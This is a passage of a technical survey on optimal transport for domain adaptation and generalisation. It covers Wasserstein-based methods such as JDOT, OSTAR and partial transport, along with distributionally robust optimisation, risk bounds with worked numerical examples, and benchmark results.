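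With the class penalty, the error on the crescents was 1.3% after a rotation of 40°, compared with 31.2% for a classifier without adaptation. The error with the penalty rose to 19.6% at 50° and 50.8% at 90°. Courty and colleagues point out that rotating the crescents 90° in the opposite direction and exchanging the labels would have produced a similar target sample. The unlabelled data therefore give no reason to prefer the correct rotation.

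On Office-Caltech, a collection of object photographs from four sources, the method raised the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on neural-network features from 65.20% to 88.18%. The best competing method reached 86.72%. Courty and colleagues tuned every method on labelled target images, which a learner in this setting doesn't have. When they allowed three labelled target images per class, accuracy on older, hand-designed features was 46.6% if only the final classifier used these labels, and 55.6% if the transport plan also excluded source-target pairs with different labels.

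The survey *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the weighted average is defined only for source points in the sample, so the method cannot move a new source point. This matters little once the classifier is trained, because the classifier takes target inputs unchanged.

### Learning features with a small distance

Shen and colleagues leave the inputs where they are and train a network to represent both domains by features with a small W1. They train three networks together: a feature extractor, a classifier that predicts labels from the features, and a critic that estimates W1 between the two sets of features. The training loop is:

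1. Draw 32 labelled source examples and 32 unlabelled target inputs, and compute their features.
2. Update the critic five times, to increase the difference between its average outputs on source and target features minus the gradient penalty. The penalty has the usual weight of 10 and also applies at the features themselves.
3. Update the classifier to reduce its cross-entropy on the source examples.
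4. Update the feature extractor to reduce the same cross-entropy plus the critic's estimate of W1, now without the gradient penalty.
5. Return to step 1 until the networks stop changing.

A coefficient sets the weight of W1 against the cross-entropy in step 4, though the printed algorithm omits it.

An earlier method, DANN, has the same structure but trains a domain classifier instead of a critic, and changes the features to make the domains harder for it to distinguish. Shen and colleagues argue that this fails when the domains are far apart. If the classifier gives a feature vector a probability of 0.9999 of coming from its true domain, the derivative of its cross-entropy with respect to its score is only 0.0001, so the features barely change. A critic with slope near 1 gives a useful gradient at any distance.

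The loop reduces estimates of two terms of the bound, R_S and W1, but does not control K or λ. The network can shrink its features, which lowers W1 but leaves the bound unchanged. The critic's estimate of W1 may also be far from the true value.

In results from 2018, training a model to reduce the Wasserstein-1 distance raised average accuracy on Amazon reviews from 77.84% without adaptation to 82.43%. Each task trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on another. The best other method, which aligns the covariances of the features, reached 82.16%. On Office-Caltech, accuracy rose from 85.44% to 92.74%, compared with 92.03% for a method that minimises the MMD.

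Adaptation clearly helped in these experiments, but the evidence that W1 is better than other distances is weak. Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings by grid search and reported its best results, without error bars. The W1 method beat its best rivals by 0.27 and 0.71 percentage points. One of the four Office-Caltech domains has only 157 images, so classifying one more image correctly there raises the accuracy on a task by at least 0.6 points.

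### Transporting inputs and predicted labels together

Neither method uses predictions for the target when it matches the domains. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, introduce a method, JDOT, that does. It couples labelled source examples (X, Y) with target inputs X′, and uses the prediction h(X′) in place of the missing target label. The objective is

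min over h and couplings γ of E_γ[α·c(X, X′) + ℓ(Y, h(X′))],

where α sets the weight of distances between inputs relative to the loss. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With h fixed, it solves an ordinary transport problem. With γ fixed, it trains h on the target inputs, using the labels that γ brings to them. For the squared loss, this means fitting h(X′) to the weighted average of those labels.

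The objective is part of a bound on target risk. Take the absolute error, let α = K, and let g be any K-Lipschitz hypothesis. For any coupling,

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(g) + E|h(X′) − g(X′)|
 ≤ R_T(g) + E|h(X′) − Y| + E|Y − g(X)| + E|g(X) − g(X′)|
 ≤ E[K·c(X, X′) + |Y − h(X′)|] + R_S(g) + R_T(g).

Choosing the best coupling and the best g gives R_T(h) ≤ (JDOT objective) + λ. This bound does not require h to be Lipschitz and does not include its source risk. Courty and colleagues prove a more general version that lets g change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows on a small fraction of coupled pairs, which adds a term to the bound.

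The JDOT bound also includes a sampling term of order n^(-1/2), like the one in the bound of Redko and colleagues. The one-sided repair of their bound works here too if the predictor h is fixed in advance. But JDOT chooses h using the same samples, so a full guarantee would have to hold for every h in the class at once.

The earlier example with four labelled points per domain, two of which swap labels in the target, shows why λ is still necessary. With α = 1, JDOT moves every point 0.2 to the right and predicts its source label. Its objective is 0.2, the smallest possible, but half the predictions are wrong. Adding λ = 0.45 gives a valid bound of 0.65. The objective is below the earlier W_joint of 0.6 because JDOT uses its own predictions in place of the true target labels, so the swap does not affect it.

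On Office-Caltech, JDOT raised average accuracy from 83.92% to 89.04%, compared with 86.95% for the 2014 version of the mapping method. Courty and colleagues tuned all the methods in this comparison without target labels. JDOT did best on a regression problem, locating a device in a hallway from wifi signals after training on another device. Its estimates were within six metres for more than 98% of test points on all three tasks, at least ten percentage points ahead of every other method.

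JDOT requires a coupling of the full samples and measures distances between raw inputs, which are both drawbacks for large image collections. *DeepJDOT* (2018) instead computes small couplings between batches and measures distances between features from the deeper layers of a network that it trains at the same time.

### Benchmarks without target labels

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 adaptation methods on simulated and real data, and tuned them without target labels. For one tuning criterion, they adapted a model from source to target, used it to label the target data, adapted back using those labels, and checked how well the resulting model recovered the source labels. The table gives the accuracy of the transport methods on some of the datasets.

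| | Simulated conditional shift | Simulated label shift | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon reviews | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Exact transport plan | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Plan with class penalty | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Linear transport map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| JDOT | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
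| Trained on target labels | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Exact transport and JDOT match a classifier trained on target labels when the inputs within each class move, but they do much worse than no adaptation when only the class proportions change. JDOT did worse than the no-adaptation baseline on six of the eight real datasets. Part of that difference may come from the classifier, since JDOT had to use a support vector machine while the baseline used whichever classifier suited the source best. The linear map, which treats both domains as Gaussian and transports one onto the other, was the most reliable method overall. It never did worse than the baseline on the real datasets, but its gains were often small.

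Some transport methods lost up to 10% in accuracy when tuned without target labels. These figures are slightly favourable because Lalou and colleagues used target accuracy across the real datasets to choose which tuning criterion to report for each method.

Methods that align features by W1 are mostly absent from comparisons in 2025 and 2026. *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists 18 competing methods for image classification, none of which uses the Wasserstein distance. *Semantic Bridging Domains* (2026) includes one transport method, RWOT from 2020, among its older baselines. One reason is that many benchmarks no longer provide the source data. The protocol in *COSMO* (2026) provides a model trained on the source, a pretrained vision-language model and unlabelled target images, so there is no source sample from which to compute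 W1.

Large pretrained models have also raised the baseline. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. According to *DAM* (2025), CLIP reaches 72.2% accuracy on Office-Home (photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of object) without any training on the task, while a network trained only on the source reaches 58.7%. On VisDA-C, which goes from synthetic to real images, CLIP reaches 87.2% and the source-only network 46.9%. SHOT, a widely used adaptation method without a vision-language model, reaches 71.8% on Office-Home and 82.4% on VisDA-C, both below CLIP without adaptation.

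### Unequal class proportions

Transport fails under label shift because a coupling must account for all the mass in both distributions. If 50% of the source and 90% of the target is positive, any coupling must send at least 40% of the mass from source negatives to target positives. Once the source points have moved, at least four ninths of the training points among the target's positives are labelled "negative". Courty and colleagues acknowledge that their class penalty needs equal class proportions, but consider this a mild requirement because small deviations do little harm in practice.

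Learned features have the same problem. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same fraction q of each domain positive. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.5| on the source and at least |q − 0.9| on the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors has q = 0.5 and is wrong on at least 40% of the target.

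Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind that also covers imperfect alignment. They measure distance by d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence (in bits) of the two distributions from their midpoint. Their proof combines three facts:

- d_JS obeys the triangle inequality.
- Predictions depend only on the features, so d_JS between the predictions in the two domains is at most d_JS between the features.
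- Within a domain, d_JS between the true and predicted label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate.

Going from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and the target labels, gives

d_JS(labels) ≤ √R_S(h) + d_JS(features) + √R_T(h).

For proportions of 0.5 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.7. The KL divergences from it are 0.126 and 0.168, which average 0.147, so d_JS between the labels is 0.383. With perfectly aligned features, √R_S + √R_T is at least 0.383. A classifier with no source errors therefore has a target error rate of at least 14.7%, and the two error rates add up to at least 7.3% for any classifier. The direct argument gives 40% in both cases, so Zhao's bound is far from tight here. Zhao and colleagues say it is not necessarily the tightest possible.

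The direct argument also has a version for W1. By duality, the average prediction of a K-Lipschitz hypothesis differs between the domains by at most K·W1. With the absolute error,

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ 0.4 − K·W1.

Since this holds for every hypothesis in the class, λ is also at least 0.4 − K·W1. If W1 falls below 0.4/K, λ must therefore be greater than zero.

Minimising the upper bound can select the worse of two representations. Suppose that in the first representation the feature z equals the true label. The source has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the target has 10% at 0 and 90% at 1. The hypothesis h(z) = z has K = 1 and makes no errors in either domain, λ is 0 and W1 is 0.4, so the bound is 0.8. The second representation moves 40% of the target mass, all with true label 1, from 1 to 0, which a network can do if the target inputs look different from the source inputs. W1 falls to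 0 and the source risk stays at 0, but λ rises to 0.4, so the bound falls to 0.4. The target risk, however, rises from 0 to 0.4.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on four tasks between collections of handwritten or photographed digits whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline agrees with the lower bound, but it does not show that unequal proportions were the cause, since alignment can also pair the wrong classes when the proportions are equal.

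Small batches from two domains differ in class proportions even when the domains do not. With two equally common classes and 32 random points per domain, the number of points from each class differs between the batches by about three on average, so any coupling of the batches must pair about 10% of the mass across classes. With 65 equally common classes and 65 points per domain, it must mispair about half. Lalou and colleagues also found that mapping methods, which use the whole sample, did poorly on the image collections with many classes.

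### Mapping each class and reweighting

In the example with two representations, the class-by-class bound of Yeom and colleagues is 0 for the first, because the classifier makes no source errors and the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains. This suggests aligning each class separately and correcting the class proportions by reweighting. But the target inputs are unlabelled, so their classes are unknown.

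Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, propose a method called OSTAR for this problem. It first trains a feature extractor on the source and freezes it. It then learns a neural network φ and class proportions p such that mapping each source class with φ and mixing the mapped classes in proportions p reproduces the distribution of target features. Among the pairs (φ, p) that achieve this, OSTAR looks for the one that moves the classes least, measured by the average squared distance moved within each class, summed over classes. The classifier used on the target is trained on the mapped and reweighted source examples.

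In the example, setting the proportions to 10% and 90% reproduces the target without moving any point. Swapping the two classes and setting the proportions to 90% and 10% also reproduces it, but moves every point a distance of 1. OSTAR therefore selects the first solution, which is correct.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, and matches both the classes and their proportions, under four assumptions:

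- The source classes form separate clusters.
- The map sends each source class onto a single target class.
- Pairing each source class with the same class in the target gives the smallest total W2 distance of all pairings.
- No target class has the same distribution as a mixture of the others.

The third assumption matters most, and nobody can check it without target labels. If the classes had changed places in the example, OSTAR would still leave every point where it is and get every target label wrong.

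In practice, OSTAR estimates the target's class proportions from the classifier's confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier labels as positive 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in the mapped source, and 83% of all examples in the target. The target's positive share π must then satisfy 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.83, so π = 0.9. This estimate requires the classifier's error rates within each class to be the same on the mapped source as on the target.

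Kirchmeyer and colleagues also bound the target risk. For K-Lipschitz classifiers it is at most the risk on the mapped and reweighted source, plus

(2K / smallest class proportion) × W1(mapped source features, target features),

plus a term that vanishes when the estimated proportions are correct. The division makes rare classes expensive. With K = 0.5 and W1 = 0.02, the shift term is 0.04 if both classes have a share of one half, and 0.2 if the rarer class has a share of 0.1. The theorem is about error rates, so the Lipschitz condition also requires a gap between the regions to which the classifier assigns different labels.

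### Leaving mass unmatched

Class proportions differ most when the target lacks some of the source classes, as when a classifier trained on 65 kinds of object is used in an office that contains 25 of them. In *Theoretical Performance Guarantees for Partial Domain Adaptation via Partial Optimal Transport*, Naram, Hellström and colleagues (2025) allow the transport plan to ignore part of the source. The partial Wasserstein distance PW_a is the least cost of moving a total mass a, with no point sending or receiving more than its own mass. They also multiply the source masses by 1/b, with b between 0 and 1, so that part of the source can supply the target's whole mass.

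For example, suppose half the source is at 0 and half is at 5, where the points at 5 belong to a class that the target lacks, and all of the target is at 0.1. Ordinary transport has to move the points at 5 too, so W1 is (0.1 + 4.9)/2 = 2.5. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the source has mass 1 at each point. The best plan moves only the mass at 0, so the partial distance is 0.1.

For a classifier that is K-Lipschitz in the features and a loss between 0 and 1 that obeys the triangle inequality, Naram and colleagues prove a bound on the average loss over the target sample. At a = 1 it is

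Σ_i p_i·ℓ(h(x_i), y_i) + 2K·PW₁ + 2·L_max.

The weight p_i is the mass that source point i sends in the optimal plan, so source examples that send no mass do not count. In the example, the outliers have weight 0. The weights can also correct class proportions. Suppose half the source and 90% of the target are positive, and the features equal the labels. Setting b = 5/9 lets each source class send a mass of up to 0.9. The plan then takes a mass of 0.1 from the negatives and 0.9 from the positives, which matches the target proportions, and leaves it all in place, so the transport cost is zero. With b = 1, the plan would again have to match some source negatives to target positives.

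The last term plays the role of λ but is much stricter. L_max is the largest loss on any single source or target example, for the classifier that makes this maximum smallest. If a source example and a target example have the same features but labels at distance 1 under the loss, L_max is at least 0.5 and the bound is vacuous. A second version of the bound also transports predicted labels, as JDOT does, and replaces part of this maximum with a weighted average.

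WARMPOT, a training method inspired by the bounds, minimises the weighted source loss plus the partial distance, computed in batches. It uses cross-entropy, which doesn't meet the bounds' conditions on the loss. Naram and colleagues tested it on Office-Home with all 65 classes in the source and 25 in the target. On one of the twelve tasks, the classes missing from the target made up 58.41% of the source images but received 6.04% of the weight.

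Average accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 76.0% when all source examples had equal weight. An older heuristic, which weights each source class by how often the model predicts it on the target, also reached 77.6%. The strongest complete method in the comparison, ARPM, reached 81.7%, and 82.0% after Naram and colleagues replaced its weights with theirs. This gain of 0.3 points is smaller than the standard deviations of the two averages over repeated runs, which were 0.7 and 0.4 points.

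## Bounds for target domains not known in advance

The methods of the previous section use unlabelled target inputs, which an email provider does not have while a new customer's inbox is empty. The provider can still look for a hypothesis that works acceptably on every target within some distance of the source, but it has to assume that the real target lies within that distance. Every bound needs some assumption of this kind, because any spam filter would always be wrong on a target whose labels are the opposite of its answers.

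### The worst risk in a Wasserstein ball

Distributionally robust optimisation picks the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case risk over an ambiguity set, the set of distributions it guards against. Here the set is a ball of radius r, which contains every distribution P whose W1 distance from the training data P̂_S is at most r. The worst risk of a hypothesis is

R_r(h) = max over P with W1(P, P̂_S) ≤ r of R_P(h).

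At r = 0 this is the empirical risk, and the method is ordinary training. Unless stated otherwise, W1 in this section compares distributions of labelled examples, so the ball can contain distributions that differ in labels as well as in inputs.

Let L(h) be the Lipschitz constant of the loss of h. By duality, no distribution in the ball can raise the risk by more than L(h)·r, so

R_r(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + L(h)·r.

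*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, calls this Lipschitz regularisation, because the extra term penalises losses that vary a lot. The two sides are equal if the loss keeps rising at the rate L(h) however far one moves from some training example, as a convex loss on an unbounded space does in at least one direction. An adversary can then take a tiny fraction ε of the mass and move it a distance r/ε. This costs r and raises the average loss by nearly ε × L(h) × r/ε = L(h)·r. (Strictly, the worst risk is then a supremum that no single distribution may attain.)

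If the loss levels off, moving mass farther eventually adds little loss, so the worst-case risk rises by less than L·r. In the earlier example with a steep sigmoid, the largest possible rise at r = 0.2 was 0.51, while L·r was 2. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) obtains a lower bound on the worst-case risk by giving each training example its own budget r and averaging the results. The true worst case can be higher because the adversary may pool the budgets. Suppose a classifier is right on two training examples, which lie 0.1 and 0.9 from the decision boundary, and r = 0.05. With separate budgets, half the mass of the near example and 6% of the far one can cross, for an average error rate of 0.28. If the adversary uses the whole budget on the near example, all of its mass crosses and the error rate is 0.5.

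To compute the worst risk, one uses a dual formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number q, the price of a unit of transport:

R_r(h) = min over q ≥ 0 of ( q·r + E[ max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − q·c(Z, z′)) ] ),

where Z is a random training example and ℓ is the loss of h. At q = L(h) no move pays for itself, so the inner maximum is ℓ(Z) and the formula gives R̂_S(h) + L(h)·r again. At lower prices the inner maximum is a search over all possible examples, which is intractable for most losses, as Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, point out. They replace it with a smooth average over random points near each training example. That makes training practical, but such an average never exceeds the maximum, so the result can fall below the true worst risk and is not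 a safe bound.

### A penalty on the weights

In linear regression the worst risk has a simple form. Let the loss be the absolute error |y − ⟨w, x⟩|, measure changes in the inputs by Euclidean distance, and forbid changes in the labels. The loss is convex in x and has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖, so

R_r(w) = average absolute error + r·‖w‖.

Suppose that in the source domain two features both equal the label, so x₁ = x₂ = y, and |y| averages 1. Any weights on the two features that add up to 1 then fit the training data perfectly.

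| Weights | Training error | ‖w‖ | Worst risk at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | 0 | 3.61 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Ordinary training does not favour any of these. Robust optimisation selects (0.5, 0.5), for which the worst target adds 0.14 to both features of every example. Shrinking these weights by 10% would lower the penalty by only 0.014 but raise the training error by 0.1.

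The penalty depends on the ground cost. If the ground cost is the largest change in any one feature, the Lipschitz constant is |w₁| + |w₂|, so the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same penalty. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) treats other convex Lipschitz losses of a linear predictor in a similar way, including losses for choosing a portfolio.

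If L(h) is the same for every hypothesis, the penalty doesn't change which hypothesis is chosen. For example, a newsvendor chooses a stock of papers before knowing the demand, and loses 1 for each unsold copy and 3 for each copy they are short. L(h) is 3 for every stock, because a one-unit change in demand changes the loss by at most 3. The worst risk is therefore the ordinary risk plus 3r, so robust optimisation and ordinary training lead to the same stock.

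Robust optimisation can also help when the loss jumps and no finite L exists. *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives an example in which the source is uniform between 0 and 1. One hypothesis has a loss of 1 on every input. The second has zero loss on inputs below 1 and a large loss, say 10, on inputs of 1 or more. Ordinary training always selects the second, because all the training inputs are below 1. An adversary with budget r can move a fraction √(2r) of the inputs up to 1. At r = 0.01 this fraction is 14%, so the second hypothesis has a worst-case risk of 1.4. With enough data, robust optimisation then selects the first hypothesis, whose risk is always 1.

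### A radius set by unlabelled target data

Lee and Raginsky also use robust optimisation for domain adaptation, with unlabelled target inputs to set the radius. Suppose r is large enough for the ball around the source to contain the target. Let h be the hypothesis with the lowest worst risk, g the one with the lowest target risk, and L the largest Lipschitz constant of any loss in the class. Then, apart from sampling error,

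R_T(h) ≤ R_r(h) ≤ R_r(g) ≤ R_T(g) + 2L·r.

The last step holds because any two distributions in the ball are at most 2r apart. The bound compares h directly with the best hypothesis for the target, as an ordinary learning bound does when there is no shift. It contains neither the source risk nor λ.

λ is absent because r limits the distance between distributions of labelled examples. Unlabelled data reveal only the distance between the inputs, so Lee and Raginsky need an assumption that makes the two distances equal. They suppose that an invertible map carries the source inputs to the target inputs, that every input keeps its label distribution when it moves, and that this map is also an optimal transport map. Moving the labelled examples then costs no more than moving the inputs.

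The requirement that the map be optimal takes the place of λ. In the earlier two-point example with swapped labels, the map from x to 1 − x is invertible and sends each input to one with the same label. But the optimal plan leaves all the inputs in place, so a learner that sets r = 0 gets every target label wrong. Without target labels, nobody can check whether the true map is optimal.

The radius is the plug-in distance plus two terms that account for sampling error, each of order n^(-1/d). These terms are larger than necessary, because the one-sided inequality derived earlier for the plug-in distance needs only a term of order n^(-1/2). Even with that smaller term, the upward bias of the plug-in distance would make the radius too large in high dimensions.

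### Ordinary training, robust optimisation and robust satisficing

Most earlier guarantees for robust optimisation concern either a target equal to the source or the worst distribution in the ball. Those bounds only get worse as r grows, so they cannot show why anyone would choose a large radius. Li and colleagues instead bound the risk on one given target, which may lie outside the ball. They also study robust satisficing, a newer method that fixes a tolerance ε instead of a radius. It looks for the hypothesis with the smallest k such that, for every distribution P,

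R_P(h) ≤ (lowest empirical risk) + ε + k·W1(P, P̂_S).

For a convex loss on an unbounded space, this means choosing the hypothesis with the smallest L(h) among those whose training risk is within ε of the best. Robust optimisation minimises training risk plus the penalty r·L(h), instead of minimising L(h) under a constraint on training risk.

Write R*_S for the lowest source risk in the class and W1 for the distance from source to target. Apart from sampling terms of order n^(-1/2), the three bounds on target risk are:

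- ordinary training: R*_S + L·W1
- robust optimisation: R*_S + L·max(W1 − r, 0) + Λ_r
- robust satisficing: R*_S + k·W1 + ε

Λ_r is the amount by which the worst risk of the best source hypothesis exceeds its source risk. (Li and colleagues subtract the lowest possible target risk from both sides, which changes nothing in the comparison.)

A larger r reduces the part of the shift that lies outside the ball but increases Λ_r. Suppose L = 1, W1 = 0.2, and the best source hypothesis has a Lipschitz constant of 0.4, so Λ_r = 0.4r. The two shift terms then add up to 0.2 at r = 0, 0.14 at r = 0.1, 0.08 at r = 0.2, and 0.2 at r = 0.5. The sum is smallest when r equals the true distance, W1. Robust satisficing has the same trade-off, since a larger ε lowers k but raises the tolerance term.

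Comparing these bounds directly overstates the advantage of robust optimisation. By the definition of Λ_r and duality, the best source hypothesis also satisfies the second bound for every r. With unlimited data and a single best source hypothesis, ordinary training finds that hypothesis and so has the same guarantee. The bound for ordinary training looks worse only because it uses L, the constant of the steepest loss in the class. Robust optimisation does have an advantage when several hypotheses tie for best on the source. In the regression example, ordinary training might return (3, −2), whereas the bound for robust optimisation can use (0.5, 0.5) as the best source hypothesis.

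In the earlier example, with loss |1 − θx| and all the source mass at x = 1, the linear bound for ordinary training is exact. The same example also shows how the three methods differ. The table gives the risk and its bound for two targets, each with all its mass at a single point.

| Method | θ | Risk at x = 3 | Bound | Risk at x = 0.5 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
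| Robust optimisation, r = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robust satisficing, ε = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Robust optimisation changes nothing here. Its objective, 1 − θ + θr, is lowest at θ = 1 for any r below 1 and at θ = 0 for any r above 1. Robust satisficing allows a source risk of 0.6 to get a flatter loss, which improves performance on the distant target but worsens it on the near one.

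Older guarantees often required the ball around the training data to contain the true source distribution, which needs a radius of order n^(-1/d). Li and colleagues avoid that rate by controlling errors in expected losses instead of the distance between the sample and its distribution. In the dual formula, the worst-case risk is a sample average of a function determined by h and the dual variable q, and q never needs to exceed L. The sample average therefore need only be accurate over the hypothesis class and the single parameter q, which gives an error of order n^(-1/2). In the bound for robust satisficing, the term due to q is 48 × L × diameter/√n, or 0.024 for L = 0.5, a diameter of 1 and a million points.

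The bounds can still depend on dimension through the complexity of the class of losses, which they measure by an integral of covering numbers. For the class of all L-Lipschitz losses on a cube, that integral is infinite when d ≥ 2. The bounds also contain the true W1, so choosing r well requires knowing it.

### Knowing the size or the direction of the shift

Li and colleagues compare the two robust methods when the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust optimisation can then set r = W1, so the ball covers the target and the term L·max(W1 − r, 0) is zero. For robust satisficing, they set the tolerated loss to the worst risk of the ordinary hypothesis over the same ball. The penalties Λ_r and ε then agree up to sampling error, but the satisficing bound still contains the term k·W1, so the bounds favour robust optimisation.

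They tested this on a newsvendor who stocks two products with Gaussian demand. Each unit short costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other. Since robust optimisation over the full ball would change nothing for such losses, they restricted the ball to Gaussians with the same covariance as the source. Over 500 random directions, robust optimisation had lower losses overall than robust satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training. Robust optimisation orders more of the product with the costlier shortage, so it gained a lot when demand for that product rose and lost a little in other directions.

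In the opposite case, the learner knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. Robust satisficing then has the smaller penalty, because it targets the guessed distribution rather than the worst one in a ball. It also has the smaller shift term if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true one, which is 40% of the true distance when k = 0.6L. If the guess is correct or too high, the ball covers the target and the theory doesn't show which method is better. If the known direction is also the worst one, robust optimisation has the better bound unless the guess is far too low.

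An inventory problem with ten stores gave similar results. Demand rose in a known direction, and stores covered shortages with transfers from other stores or emergency orders at 30 per unit. When the guess was far below the true shift, robust satisficing had the lowest total cost. When the guess was too high and advance orders cost only 5 per unit, robust optimisation bought far too much stock and did worse than ordinary training. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, it ordered less and did better than robust satisficing.

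### Mixtures and barycentres of several sources

With labelled data from several sources, a learner can judge from their differences how far a new domain might lie. Yeom and colleagues compare the unseen target with a mixture of the sources in proportions α_j:

R_T(h) ≤ Σ_j α_j·R_j(h) + L·W1(P_T, Σ_j α_j·P_j),

where R_j and P_j are the risk and distribution of source j. The bound holds for all proportions, so the most favourable ones count. If the target is itself a mixture of the sources, the distance is zero and the target risk is at most the highest source risk. Otherwise one has to assume a limit on the distance to the nearest mixture.

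Yeom and colleagues also try to link the class-by-class distances between domains to a training loss that pulls features of the same class together. Their inequality bounds each distance by the sum of that loss, a scatter term and the diameter of the feature space. But W1 never exceeds the diameter, so the inequality holds for any value of the loss and gives no reason to reduce it.

A Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared W2 distance to the sources, averages positions instead of proportions. Suppose a class lies at 0 in one source and at 10 in another. The even mixture has half its mass at each point, while the barycentre has all its mass at 5. For a target with the class at 5, W1 is 5 from the mixture and 0 from the barycentre. For a target that is an even mixture of the sources, W1 is 0 from the mixture and 5 from the barycentre. The barycentre therefore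 suits intermediate domains, such as a camera angle between two known ones.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, apply the bound of Shen and colleagues with the barycentre B as the source:

R_T(h) ≤ R_B(h) + 2K·W1(B, P_T) + λ.

The barycentre has no labelled examples, so the method computes one barycentre per class and gives its points that label. It then guards against all distributions in a ball around each barycentre, whose radius is the W2 distance to the farthest source. In the example the radius is 5, which covers a class at any point from 0 to 10 but not one at 12. This assumes that each class in the unseen domain lies no further from its barycentre than it does in the farthest source.

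Such balls can be too large to be useful. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, the balls for any two of the five classes overlapped. The worst case then includes a target in which two classes look exactly alike, so no classifier can separate them. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore require the worst-case distributions of different classes to stay a minimum distance apart, which adds an assumption about the target.

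Their classifier also transports the target inputs to the barycentre at test time, so it uses some information about the target. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the classifier trained on five images per class from each source averaged 43.9% accuracy with this step and 39.1% without it.

*Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) addresses the risk that a learned representation raises λ. Its bound replaces λ with a term that does not depend on the representation, and adds a term that measures the error in reconstructing inputs from their features. This reconstruction term is large when the representation discards useful information. However, the reconstruction term and the distance to the target both involve the unseen domain, which the paper acknowledges makes the bound intractable for domain generalisation.

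### Domains as random draws

Instead of limiting the distance to the target, one can assume that nature draws domains at random, as it draws examples within a domain. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, suppose that source and target domains come from the same distribution over environments and that the target is independent of the sources. For a fixed hypothesis and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that its risk on a new domain differs from its average risk over domains by t or more is at most

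√(2I)/(2t),

where I is the mutual information between a labelled example and the identity of its domain. With I = 0.02 and t = 0.2, this probability is at most 0.5. Duality and Markov's inequality give a W1 version, in which the probability is at most L/t times the average distance between a domain and the mixture of all domains. Either way the guarantee covers most domains and not every one.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, add geometry to this picture. They treat each domain as a point in a space whose distance is W2, and the m source domains as independent draws from a distribution over such points. Their bound on the average risk over domains has the usual terms for learning within each domain, a complexity term for learning across domains, and a term for the chance of unrepresentative sources.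 The proof gives the last of these as

6·√( (C − 1)·ln(2/δ) / (m·κ) ).

C limits how much any domain may differ from the average of all domains. It is the largest mean square, across domains, of the ratio between a domain's density and the average density. Four equally common domains that do not overlap have C = 4, and infinitely many such domains would make C infinite. κ is a lower bound on the Ricci curvature of the representation space and must be positive, as it is for a sphere. Given this bound, the squared W2 distance between a domain and the average is at most 2/κ times their KL divergence. The theory also assumes that all domains share one labelling function, which rules out concept shift, and it uses the same kernel conditions as Redko and colleagues.

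With three source domains, C = 4, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the term is 11.5, so the bound is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 40,000 source domains. For such a loss, the same proof without geometry gives 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), which is smaller unless κ exceeds 8(C − 1), or 24 here. κ does exceed this on small or high-dimensional spheres, since a sphere of dimension s and radius ρ has κ = (s − 1)/ρ².

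But shrinking the sphere only rescales the features. The kernel conditions fix the Lipschitz constant of the loss, L, at 1. Without them, the term would contain a factor L, which grows as fast as √κ falls when the sphere shrinks.

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the role of curvature by training networks whose features lie on several small spheres with learned centres. On three image collections, smaller spheres usually went with a smaller gap between target and source error, except when photographs were the target on PACS. The training kept the centres apart, so smaller spheres also made each cluster tighter relative to the distance between clusters, which might explain the result without curvature. Separate spheres also do not form the connected space that the theorem requires. The gap also usually fell as the number of source domains rose from one to three to six, though the additional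 three were blends of the original ones rather than newly drawn domains.

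## How well the bounds track measured target error

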